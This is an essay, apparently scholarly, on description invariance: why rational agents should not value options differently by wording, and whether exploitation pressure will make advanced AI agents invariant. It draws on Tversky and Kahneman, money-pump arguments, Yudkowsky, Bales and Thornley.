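# Description Invariance as a Coherence Requirement for Advanced AI Agents

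## What description invariance requires

Description invariance is the principle that an agent should not change how it values or chooses between options merely because they are worded differently. Economists and psychologists have long treated it as one of the least controversial requirements of rational choice, but people readily violate it. It now matters for AI agents too, because they advise and decide on options they know mostly through text.

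The best-known violation comes from the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

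| | Gain wording (152 respondents) | Loss wording (155 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Programme A: 200 people saved. Chosen by 72% | Programme C: 400 people die. Chosen by 22% |
| Gamble | Programme B: 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Chosen by 28% | Programme D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die. Chosen by 78% |

Both columns describe the same two programmes. Saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, so A and C are the same sure outcome. In both columns, the gamble has a one-in-three chance that everybody lives and a two-in-three chance that everybody dies. On average, it also saves 200 people and loses 400. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

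Each description, such as "200 saved", is a frame, and a change in choice that follows a change of frame is a framing effect. A common measure of its size is the framing gap, the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 points. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody gave two conflicting answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the respondents would have taken the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, since a smaller share could not produce a 50-point gap. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report giving both versions to the same people and discussing the answers with them. Many wanted to stay cautious about lives saved and to gamble over lives lost, but also wanted their answers to be consistent.

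The pair explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less the further the outcome is from that point. Saving 200 people for certain then seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while losing 400 for certain seems worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. Changing the wording from "saved" to "die" moves the reference point from everybody dead to everybody alive, so people switch from preferring the certain option to preferring the gamble.

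### The formal statement

Write d for a description, o(d) for the option that the description picks out, and v(d) for the value that the agent puts on the option when it comes under that description. Description invariance is then the condition that, for any two descriptions d and d′,

o(d) = o(d′) implies v(d) = v(d′).

Equivalently, there must be a valuation u of the options themselves such that v(d) = u(o(d)) for every description d. The agent may need the wording to work out which option is on offer, but once it knows that, the wording should make no further difference.

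In the disease problem, o(A) = o(C) and o(B) = o(D). Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, call such descriptions extensionally equivalent because they denote the same programme. An invariant agent therefore has v(A) = v(C) and v(B) = v(D). Someone who shares the majority preference in both versions has v(A) > v(B) and v(D) > v(C). Together, these imply v(A) > v(B) = v(D) > v(C) = v(A), which is impossible.

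Description invariance doesn't favour either programme. An agent that always takes the sure option is invariant, and so is one that always gambles. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1981 that coherence (the fit of an agent's preferences with one another) requires people to remove an inconsistency but doesn't determine which preference they should give up, and that the answer isn't obvious in the disease problem.

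The economist Kenneth Arrow called description invariance "extensionality", a term from logic. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), he described it as a part of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it". For example, if a shopper's income and all prices double, the shopper can afford the same baskets of goods as before. Economists take for granted that the shopper will buy the same basket, although the description of the budget has changed. Arrow contrasted this with an experiment in which physicians compared surgery with radiation for cancer. Surgery was preferred by 84% of those who read the chances of survival at each stage, but by only 50% of a separate group who read the chances of dying, which are just one minus the chances of survival.

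### Why it is not one of the axioms

Decision theory has a standard list of conditions on an agent's preferences, and description invariance is missing from it. A preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable or choiceworthy than another. A prospect is an option considered as a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. The expected utility of a prospect is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities; with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … . John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out:

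- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other or better.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third prospect.

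All four axioms concern a ranking of prospects. "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same prospect, which has one place in the ranking, so the axioms cannot represent a preference for it under one description over the other. As Tversky and Kahneman put it in 1986, theorists tacitly assume invariance when they specify the options, rather than stating it as a testable axiom.

The axioms need this silent assumption to rule out framing effects. If they are applied to descriptions instead, an agent can rank the four descriptions in the order A, B, D, C. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it reproduces the majority's choices in both versions of the disease problem. It is contradictory only once A is identified with C, and B with D. A proof that an agent's preferences over descriptions are complete and transitive would therefore not show that the agent is invariant.

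Another of the 1981 experiments separates violations of independence from violations of invariance. Given a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, 78% of respondents took the $30. When Tversky and Kahneman cut both chances to a quarter, leaving a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30 option. That pattern conflicts with independence, and several theorists have defended it as reasonable. A third version was a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose in advance. The overall chances are again 25% and 20%, yet 74% chose the $30. Dropping independence doesn't account for the change from 42% to 74%, because the prospects are the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules out such cases through a technical assumption that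 compound lotteries reduce to simple ones, which is in effect part of description invariance.

A good part of the dispute over framing depends on completeness. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither ranks one above the other nor counts them as exactly equal. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give the example of a hat that somebody values at between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which they would be indifferent between buying it and not. Slightly improving one option can distinguish incompleteness from indifference. A small bonus settles the choice if the agent counts the options as exactly equal, but may not if it has no ranking. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgements an agent holds but doesn't oblige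 it to have a judgement about everything.

### The 1986 claim

By the mid-1980s, the standard response to experiments like these was to weaken the violated axiom until the theory fit what people do. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this response fails for invariance. They thought nobody would accept a theory as a standard of rationality if it let a prospect gain value from a change of name, yet people choose as if a new name could add value. They concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

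The conclusion depends on both premises. McKenzie and colleagues reject the first, arguing that invariance binds a rational agent only if its preferences are complete and the choice of words carries no relevant information. The second is a finding about humans and may not hold for agents built differently. Tversky and Kahneman described two mechanisms that would secure invariance. One is to rewrite every description into a single standard form before evaluating it (canonicalisation, in computer science); an agent that always restated deaths as survivors could not tell the two versions of the disease problem apart. The other is to value outcomes and probabilities linearly, so that shifting the reference point changes no comparison. People do neither spontaneously, but an engineer could try to build an agent that does one or the other.

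### Kinds of framing, and what is not framing

The disease problem is an example of gain-loss framing, which describes the outcomes of a risky choice as either gains or losses. Attribute framing does not require risk. It describes a single quality of something in either positive or negative terms. In Gold and List's example, a shop labels the same beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". People usually rate the item more highly under the positive label, and attitudes to risk cannot explain the difference.

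The two kinds of framing are often lumped together, but the human evidence suggests caution about doing so. *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016) reviews a literature of many hundreds of experiments. A 1998 meta-analysis in that literature, by Anton Kühberger, drew 230 effect sizes from 136 reports and confirmed the framing effect overall, but Kühberger thought the designs too different to speak of "the" framing effect. A language model that shows no framing effect on the disease problem may therefore still show one on the beef problem.

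Order effects occur when the sequence of options changes but the options and their wording stay fixed. The formal principle covers these effects because a reordered menu is a new description of the same menu, but reordering does not involve gain-loss wording, and the cause may be mundane. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models drift towards earlier entries as a list of candidate answers grows, even though the right answers are spread evenly along the list. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a study of 20 models, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) treat the order of prospects and gain-loss wording as separate factors.

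Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, changed the questions they put to agents built on ten language models, either with paraphrases and synonyms or with reordering, formatting and distracting material. With the two kinds of change matched for severity, answers were inconsistent about 20 percentage points more often after the paraphrases and synonyms. A single score for "robustness to prompts" would hide that difference.

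Tests of this sort usually rely on questions with right answers. For instance, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) defines a rewrite as meaning-preserving if every solution is either correct for both the original problem and the rewrite or correct for neither. This definition is workable for arithmetic problems, but the disease problem has no correct solution, so one has to judge directly whether two descriptions refer to the same option.

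Random variation between runs can be mistaken for a framing effect. According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a language model usually picks each token, or small piece of text, by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likelier tokens. At temperature zero the model should always produce the likeliest token, but *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) reports that repeated calls may still give different results. For such an agent, it makes sense to apply description invariance to the probabilities of its choices, which should be the same under d and d′. One answer to each wording proves little, so an experimenter has to repeat both wordings or collect enough cases to see whether the changes run in one direction.

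### Options that arrive as text

A shopper can inspect the beef itself, but a language-model agent usually has only the label. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) models the agent's position as a decision problem in which the agent never directly observes the true state of the world, such as the contents of a database or the user's preferences. It receives users' messages and the output of software tools, and it acts on the history of the conversation. In the notation above, the agent gets d and has to reconstruct o(d). If the reconstruction is incomplete, the wording of d can affect the agent's choice, and that wording comes from outside the agent, for example from a user, a seller's web page or another agent.

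The effect is already large enough to matter for advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports how seven models answered high-stakes questions when the same probability was stated as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32%). In 1,301 of these, it went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts, both towards "no", make up 92% of the changes. Random variation would have moved about as many answers in the opposite direction.

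Three questions about description invariance are in dispute. The first is whether capable agents will come to satisfy it. Some theorists expect they will, because an agent that changes its valuations with the wording looks open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. The second is whether agents should satisfy it. That depends partly on what makes two descriptions equivalent, since a listener can learn something from which of two true sentences a speaker chooses. The third is whether invariant agents would be safer. An agent that isn't swayed by wording is harder for a fraudster to manipulate, but it may also be harder for its overseers to talk out of a bad plan.

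## The argument that exploitation will push agents to ignore wording

The case for expecting capable agents to become invariant starts from the losses an agent could suffer if wording swayed its choices. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, linked wording and loss in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He measured a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would bet, so someone who believes a claim to degree 0.3 will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. Ramsey argued that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. If a person's beliefs broke these laws, their choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which Ramsey called absurd, and a cunning bettor could arrange bets on which the person would lose money overall whatever happened. Philosophers now call such a set of bets a Dutch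 book.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, reads Ramsey as using the sure loss to illustrate a fault the person already has, which is giving one option two different values at the same time. On this reading, the argument doesn't depend on the threat of ruin, which is easy to dismiss because cunning bettors are rare and anyone who meets one can decline to bet. Armendt calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency, and thinks it hard to find a more basic principle from which to argue that it is a flaw. He accepts that it may be minor, and that an agent may have good reason to put up with it for a large enough reward. David Lewis, in a passage quoted in Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, similarly says that the victim of a Dutch book holds "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", and that this is irrational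 whether or not it is risky.

A critic could object that an agent which hears gain wording on Monday and loss wording on Tuesday never holds two conflicting values at once and has merely changed its mind. Armendt answers a similar objection by pointing out that beliefs persist over time, and that the argument concerns these standing dispositions. A language model whose weights stay the same from Monday to Tuesday is a clear example, because on both days it is disposed to give one value under the gain wording and another under the loss wording.

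On Armendt's reading, framing sensitivity is a flaw even in an agent that never meets a trader who could exploit it. But that is a claim about how agents ought to be. A prediction about how AI agents will turn out also depends on whether the flaw leads to actual losses, because nobody has much reason to remove a flaw that causes no losses.

### A money pump made of words

Suppose an agent has a claim on a $600 fund and can settle it in two ways. It can take a sure $200, or it can gamble, with a one-in-three chance of keeping all $600 and a two-in-three chance of keeping nothing. The agent responds to wording as most people did in the disease problem. It prefers the sure option if a trader describes the options by the money it would keep, but prefers the gamble if the trader describes them by the money it would lose.

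| Wording | What the trader offers | What the agent then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Gamble | $0 |
| Gain: keep $200, or a 1/3 chance of keeping $600 | Swap the gamble for the sure option, for $1 | Sure option | $1 |
| Loss: lose $400, or a 2/3 chance of losing $600 | Swap the sure option for the gamble, for $1 | Gamble | $2 |

The agent now has what it started with, minus $2. The trader has given up nothing and can start again, so a hundred rounds would cost the agent $200.

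The fee could be much higher than $1. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives keeping or losing x dollars a weight of √x, so that each further dollar counts for less, as in prospect theory. Under gain wording, the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.16, as much as keeping $66.67 for certain. Under loss wording, it weighs ⅔ × √600 ≈ 16.33, as much as losing $266.67 for certain, which leaves $333.33. So the agent values the same gamble at about $67 under gain wording and about $333 under loss wording. A trader could buy it from the agent for $70 and sell it back for $330. Armendt describes Dutch books as a more complicated version of this manoeuvre, in which the bettor sells the agent something at the higher of the agent's two prices and buys it back at the lower.

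Several things have to be in place for the pump to run:

- The trader controls the wording, and the agent adopts each new description as it comes. With gain wording throughout, the agent would pay $1 once and then stay put.
- The agent has a strict preference under each wording, strong enough to outweigh the fee. If it counted the options as exactly equal, or had no ranking of them, it would have no clear reason to pay.
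- The agent doesn't translate between the wordings. Canonicalisation would stop the pump at once, since subtracting 400 from 600 shows that both offers concern the same $200.
- The agent doesn't plan ahead, but judges each swap as if it were the last.

Planning protects an agent from a money pump less than one might expect, so even a capable agent, which can presumably track its losses and plan ahead, may be vulnerable.

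### Whether foresight protects the agent

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if it works on an agent that knows the whole decision problem in advance, because a trader who wins by knowing more than the agent doesn't show that the agent is irrational. The $600 pump as it stands does not meet this standard, because only the trader knows that the loss wording is coming.

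An agent that knows the trader's plan can reason backwards from the last offer. Once it hears the loss wording, it will pay $1 to return to the gamble. Accepting the first swap therefore leads to the gamble minus $2, while refusing leaves it with the gamble and all its money, provided the trader then goes away. The agent refuses, so the pump never starts. An agent with foresight also escapes the textbook pump, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A and trades it for C. It foresees that trading C for B would lead it to pay to return to A, so it stops at C.

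Gustafsson responds by changing the order of the offers. In his Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter first invites the agent to pay a small fee to keep A and receive no more offers. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers to swap A for B, and if it declines again, to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would take C over A at the last step, and so would take B over C at the step before. So if it declines to pay, it will end up with B. It prefers A less the fee to B, so it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers.

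The proof doesn't directly apply to changes in wording. Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences fixed, and under his definition an agent can't strictly prefer the gamble to the sure option and also the sure option to the gamble. A framing-sensitive agent looks more like one whose preference flips. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, study flips in agents that prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. They prove that such an agent can foresee a case in which learning the answer to some question will reverse its preference between two bets, whatever the answer is. They then show that an agent that foresees such a reversal will pay to prevent it.

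An agent that foresees its own reversal can also lose money in the case of the $600 fund. This time the agent starts with the sure option, under gain wording. It knows that the trader will soon restate everything as losses and offer to swap the sure option for the gamble for free, and that it will accept. The trader now offers to settle the claim immediately for a $1 fee. Under the gain wording, the agent sees a choice between $199 and the gamble, and it prefers the $199. It therefore pays $1 to prevent its own later switch, even though it knew the full schedule and could have had $200 by refusing every offer.

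The adapted pump works only if the agent keeps its conflicting preferences when it knows the whole decision problem. Such an agent presumably knows that keeping $200 of the fund and losing $400 of it are the same outcome. If its preference still changes with the wording, the pump reveals a lasting fault in its preferences. If the conflict disappears once the agent notices that the outcomes are the same, it could lose only while it was missing something the trader knew, and by Gustafsson's standard that loss isn't evidence of irrational preferences. People seem to fall between these cases, like the respondents who felt torn after seeing both versions of the disease problem.

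The agent also loses only because it doesn't make the later decision in advance. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues more generally that a logically competent agent can be exploited only if it decides on offers separately. An agent that made one choice covering all present and future offers would keep the sure option, refuse the swap, and pay nothing. Rabinowicz grants that this is hard to do over time, since an agent's self-control may not reach far into the future. He therefore treats these arguments as conditional advice that an agent had better have coherent preferences if it is going to decide things separately. Some AI agents could avoid deciding separately by writing themselves a rule and following it, but an agent that handles each request in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones, decides separately by design.

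One could also defend the agent by denying that it ended up with what it started with. Perhaps $200 under the loss wording is worse than $200 under the gain wording. Gustafsson points out that without some limit, such moves could excuse any behaviour. His limit is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. But anyone who uses this rule to treat the two $200 outcomes as the same has already accepted that rationality requires indifference to wording. The money pump therefore can't be used to persuade someone who doubts description invariance. It only illustrates a fault that one has to recognise on other grounds, which is how Armendt understood Dutch books.

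### Bundled bets and Schick's objection

Ramsey's case involved bets, where getting from incoherence to a sure loss requires an extra assumption. Suppose a bettor is willing to buy or sell tickets on the roll of a die at their own prices. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins. The bettor prices a ticket on "five" at 20 cents, a ticket on "six" at 20 cents, and a ticket on "five or six" at 30 cents. A bookmaker sells them the two single tickets for 40 cents and buys the combined ticket from them for 30. If the die shows five or six, the bettor collects $1 on one ticket and owes $1 on another. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor loses 10 cents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, each bet has an expected value of zero by the bettor's own odds, yet the bets together guarantee a loss.

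Write V for the value the bettor puts on a holding. To be safe from this bookmaker they need

V(five) + V(six) = V(five and six held together) = V(five or six).

The equality on the right follows from description invariance, because the pair of single tickets pays the same as the combined ticket. The equality on the left is additivity, the assumption that a bundle is worth the sum of what its parts are worth alone. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the argument simply assumes additivity. Armendt illustrates the objection with a traveller who has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a $6 cab. The traveller will bet $1 on a die landing six to win $6, or make the same bet on a five, but won't make both bets, because losing both means walking. Someone who values a bundle as a whole could see that the bookmaker's package guarantees a loss and turn it down, without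 ever giving one option two values.

Armendt replies that dollars are a poor measure of what the traveller stands to lose, and that stating the payoffs in units of value removes much of the difficulty. If compounded losses still weigh extra, then the loss on a single bet should also weigh extra when its stakes double, so the traveller should already have rejected the premise that betting odds stay the same as stakes change. Armendt doesn't offer this argument as a proof, and it leaves open cases in the other direction, such as a customer who will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together provide the same coverage.

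In the $600 pump, the agent values the same gamble differently under two wordings. This inconsistency doesn't involve adding values together, so Schick's objection to additivity doesn't apply to it. However, the trader makes money only because the agent judges each swap separately. If the trader offered both swaps as a package, to the sure option and back again for $2, the agent would refuse under either wording. Levy reports that Schick also thought a victim might realize partway through what was happening and stop trading. An agent could therefore protect its money by becoming wary of such trades while keeping its inconsistent valuations, and nothing so far shows that pressure would lead it to fix them instead.

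### The prediction about advanced AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that self-improving systems will try to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. He explained how this would happen in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), where he defined exploitation as a loss of resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and others can profit from this. Adversaries in a market have an incentive to find such irrationalities, and competing species exploit them in each other in much the same way. But these pressures act only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. A system that can examine and rewrite itself would consider every weakness it might have, and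 would have an incentive to remove them all if doing so didn't take too many resources.

If a purchasing agent paid more for a contract whenever the seller described it as avoiding a loss, sellers would learn to describe every contract that way, and the owner would eventually retrain or replace the agent. A self-improving agent could fix the problem before sellers exploited it. It could paraphrase its own past decisions, look for cases in which the paraphrase changes its answer, and correct them.

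Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, gave the prediction a more careful form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy does strictly better, and works through cases in which incoherent preferences lead to a dominated strategy. In one case, a coin toss decides whether a player gets nothing or plays a gamble, and a switch determines which gamble. Setting A gives a certain $1 million, and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the overall chances are 50% of $1 million under A and 45% of $5 million under B, and a player with the common pattern of preferences pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the toss then allows the player to play, A offers a certain $1 million, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

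The player in the coin pump learns something between the two payments. In the $600 pump the player hears only talk between them, so the waste is plainer and the fault presumably easier to find. Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, published on Arbital, a site explaining mathematics and AI alignment, gives the general argument. It starts from the claim that incoherent preferences correspond to dominated behaviour, such as paying for a series of trades that ends where it began. Strong and general optimisation should remove this behaviour whenever a better alternative takes little computation to find, and the agent that remains will look coherent to human observers. The optimisation may come from programmers who don't want their AI to waste money, from training that reinforces whatever scores better, or from the agent's changes to itself. This can work without anyone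 aiming at rationality, provided the losses are counted as losses.

Yudkowsky claims only that advanced agents will appear coherent, because perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has. His example is close to a framing effect. Suppose lemma B helps to prove theorem A. If somebody asks an agent how likely A is, and later how likely A and B are together, the mention of B may help the agent see why A is true. It may then assign the pair a higher probability than it gave A, although A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Yudkowsky expects that humans won't be able to predict any large incoherence, because the agent could find and fix any that humans could easily find.

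The prediction about framing is therefore strongest where descriptions are easy to translate into one another. A single subtraction converts one version of the disease problem into the other, so a highly optimised agent that kept losing money over the difference would be a clear counterexample. It is harder to recognise that two long contracts have the same legal effect, and no general method can decide, for every pair of computer programs, whether they behave alike. In such cases an agent may continue to respond to wording because finding the equivalence would use more resources than the mistake wastes.

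Yudkowsky lists other ways in which the prediction could fail. Some incoherence might do the agent no damage, so removing it wouldn't be worth even a little computation. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware while preventing it from modifying itself. Or some form of training might produce a capable agent but miss a particular kind of incoherence. Language models are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because a model that learns to predict human text does better if it reproduces human reactions to wording, including framing effects. Any pressure towards invariance therefore has to come from elsewhere in its training. Yudkowsky warns developers not to base a safety plan on advanced agents being coherent unless they have a fallback. The philosophers Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley dispute the inference itself, Thornley in *There are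 no coherence theorems*. Whether present-day agents lose money through wording is a question for experiments.

### Accuracy as a separate source of pressure

Another argument for invariance doesn't rely on a trader or money. The true answer to a factual question doesn't normally depend on its wording, so a process that is good at finding true answers will tend to give the same answer in every frame. If a change of frame changes the answer, either the process isn't aimed at the truth or it could be better at finding it. Physicists apply a similar test to their theories. They can choose whatever coordinates make a calculation easy, but the choice must not change the instrument readings that the theory predicts.

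For probabilities, one can work out what the inconsistency costs. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p under one wording and p′ under an equivalent one. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the penalty for each forecast be its squared distance from y. If m is the average of p and p′, then

½(p − y)² + ½(p′ − y)² = (m − y)² + ¼(p − p′)².

The left-hand side is the forecaster's average penalty over the two wordings. Answering m both times would reduce it by ¼(p − p′)², whatever the outcome. For example, a forecaster who says 40% under one wording and 60% under the other has an average penalty of 0.26, while one who says 50% both times has a penalty of 0.25. Training that rewards accuracy across varied wordings therefore pushes towards invariance even if nobody tries to cheat the forecaster. This push weakens as the two answers get closer, because the reduction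 in penalty is proportional to the square of the gap between them.

Questions about their own wording are an exception, since whether a question contains the word "die" depends on how it is phrased. The argument also doesn't count against using frames, because a well-chosen frame, like a well-chosen coordinate system, can make the truth easier to find.

The argument applies more easily to beliefs than to preferences. An agent could give every outcome the same probability under both wordings, know that 200 saved means 400 dead, and still prefer the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. It has no false belief that better truth-seeking could correct. But if the agent's task is to find out what someone else wants, it can make a factual mistake. If a health ministry has settled aims, which programme serves them best is a factual question, and an adviser that recommends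 different programmes under the two wordings is wrong at least once, unless the programmes serve those aims equally well. When the preferences are the agent's own, the case for invariance still has to rest on consistency or on the risk of loss.

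## The argument that this pressure stops short of full invariance

Exploitation pushes an agent towards invariance only to the extent that it harms the agent, and removing framing sensitivity has drawbacks too. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) weighs the harm from exploitation against the drawbacks of avoiding it, and concludes that complete immunity probably isn't worthwhile. He is responding to the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility, because an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is open to a money pump and a capable agent won't be. Description invariance isn't one of those axioms, so each step of his argument needs checking before it is applied to framing sensitivity.

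Bales objects that nobody has found a true money pump against violations of continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of some bad outcome, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That agent gets a little safety for its penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed. This objection doesn't apply to description invariance, because a change of wording does allow a guaranteed loss, as in the $600 pump. Bales's points against the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation do apply to wording, though some apply better than others.

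### What immunity is worth

Bales grants that optimisation will tend to remove flaws that hinder competence, but institutions under similar pressure have stayed exploitable. Companies compete hard, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are transitive. The textbook money pump exploits this kind of cycle. Bales infers that people rarely exploit boards this way, or that the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

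The same board is also sensitive to presentation. If the chair puts X against Y and then the winner against Z, Z wins. Starting with Y against Z makes X the winner, and starting with Z against X makes Y the winner. Whoever sets the agenda picks the result, even though nobody's opinion changes. So the example applies at least to order effects, but it is only suggestive because a developer can retrain a model in a way that a company can't retrain its directors.

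An agent gains nothing from immunity to exploitation that never happens. Bales points out that to money-pump an AI, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means to do so. For example, a trader who hopes to exploit an AI's odd preferences about a rare mineral needs access to the mineral. These conditions are easier to meet when the exploitation depends only on how options are described, because sellers already write the descriptions of their own goods. If thousands of buyers use copies of one model, a seller can test descriptions on a single copy and then use the most profitable one on every copy.

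Competition may still drive the exploiter's profit close to zero. Laibson and Yariv show in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets protect many consumers with non-standard preferences whom a monopolist could exploit. In the $600 pump, rival traders could undercut each other, offering the same swap for 50 cents and then 10 cents, until the fee barely covered the cost of trading. Their proof covers consumers with time-separable preferences, roughly those whose satisfaction in one period doesn't depend on what they consumed in another. It may not cover an agent whose valuation jumps whenever a seller rephrases an offer, and an agent tied to a single marketplace faces something closer to a monopolist.

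An agent that satisfies the axioms can also still be exploited in most of the ways people actually take advantage of one another. Fraudsters use false information, states use military threats, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. None of these methods depends on incoherent preferences. The same is true of description invariance, since an agent that values a contract equally under every true description will still overpay if the seller lies about its contents. Unlike fraud, however, truthful rewording is legal and hard to police, so an agent gains something by no longer being vulnerable to it.

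### What immunity costs

Developers who make an agent's preferences more coherent could have spent the effort on something else, such as its understanding of finance, which might save it more money. This objection is weak for simple frames, because an agent that can already subtract 400 from 600 needs only the habit of doing so.

Bales also suggests that intelligence may make coherence harder. Many animals come closer to satisfying the expected utility axioms than humans do, perhaps because a creature that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. For example, a program that receives only the numbers 200 and 600 can't respond to the difference between "saved" and "die", whereas a language model has learned much about how those words differ.

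Conflicting preferences also cause trouble when an AI trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these, and might prefer A to C. It would then give something up to swap C for A, which its maker regards as a loss. A framing-sensitive AI would have a similar difficulty. It would object to a successor that always takes the gamble when it thinks in terms of gains, and approve of the same successor when it thinks in terms of losses. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to repair their own irrationalities, but a system can't easily repair a conflict in its preferences when every possible repair goes against one of them.

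Bales therefore draws a weaker conclusion, that pressure will push AI towards immunity mainly in the situations it is likely to meet, and most strongly where exploitation is a serious risk. This suggests that a purchasing agent will become invariant to how prices and penalty clauses are worded, which sellers have an incentive to change, well before it becomes invariant to how epidemics are described.

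### Thornley's rule for refusing worse options

Thornley questions an earlier step, the claim that incoherent agents are exploitable at all. Advocates of the argument often appeal to "coherence theorems", but he replies that no theorem shows that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences can be represented in this way, but it doesn't concern losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The closest is the complete class theorem, which shows, roughly, that a policy maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities exactly when no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. But this theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

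Deriving completeness from losses therefore requires a money-pump argument, and such arguments rest on assumptions about how agents choose. In Thornley's example, an agent prefers a Fabergé egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but does not rank a long-lost wedding album against either. It starts with the egg and the dollar and knows both offers it will receive.

1. A trader offers the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may accept.
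2. The trader offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. Again the agent has no preference, so it may accept.

If it accepts both times, it has lost a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't force it to accept. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a rule of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

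The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose the rule did. The agent has turned down A, the rule forbids B because B is worse than A, and the agent has to take C although it prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. All the later options were therefore worse than A, so an agent that reasoned backwards would have kept A.

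*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen with a formal version of this defence in 2023. *On money pumps* (2001) had earlier reached a similar conclusion, that behaviour meeting none of the standard consistency assumptions can still be invulnerable to money pumps. The defence also affects the arguments for axioms other than completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms assume complete preferences.

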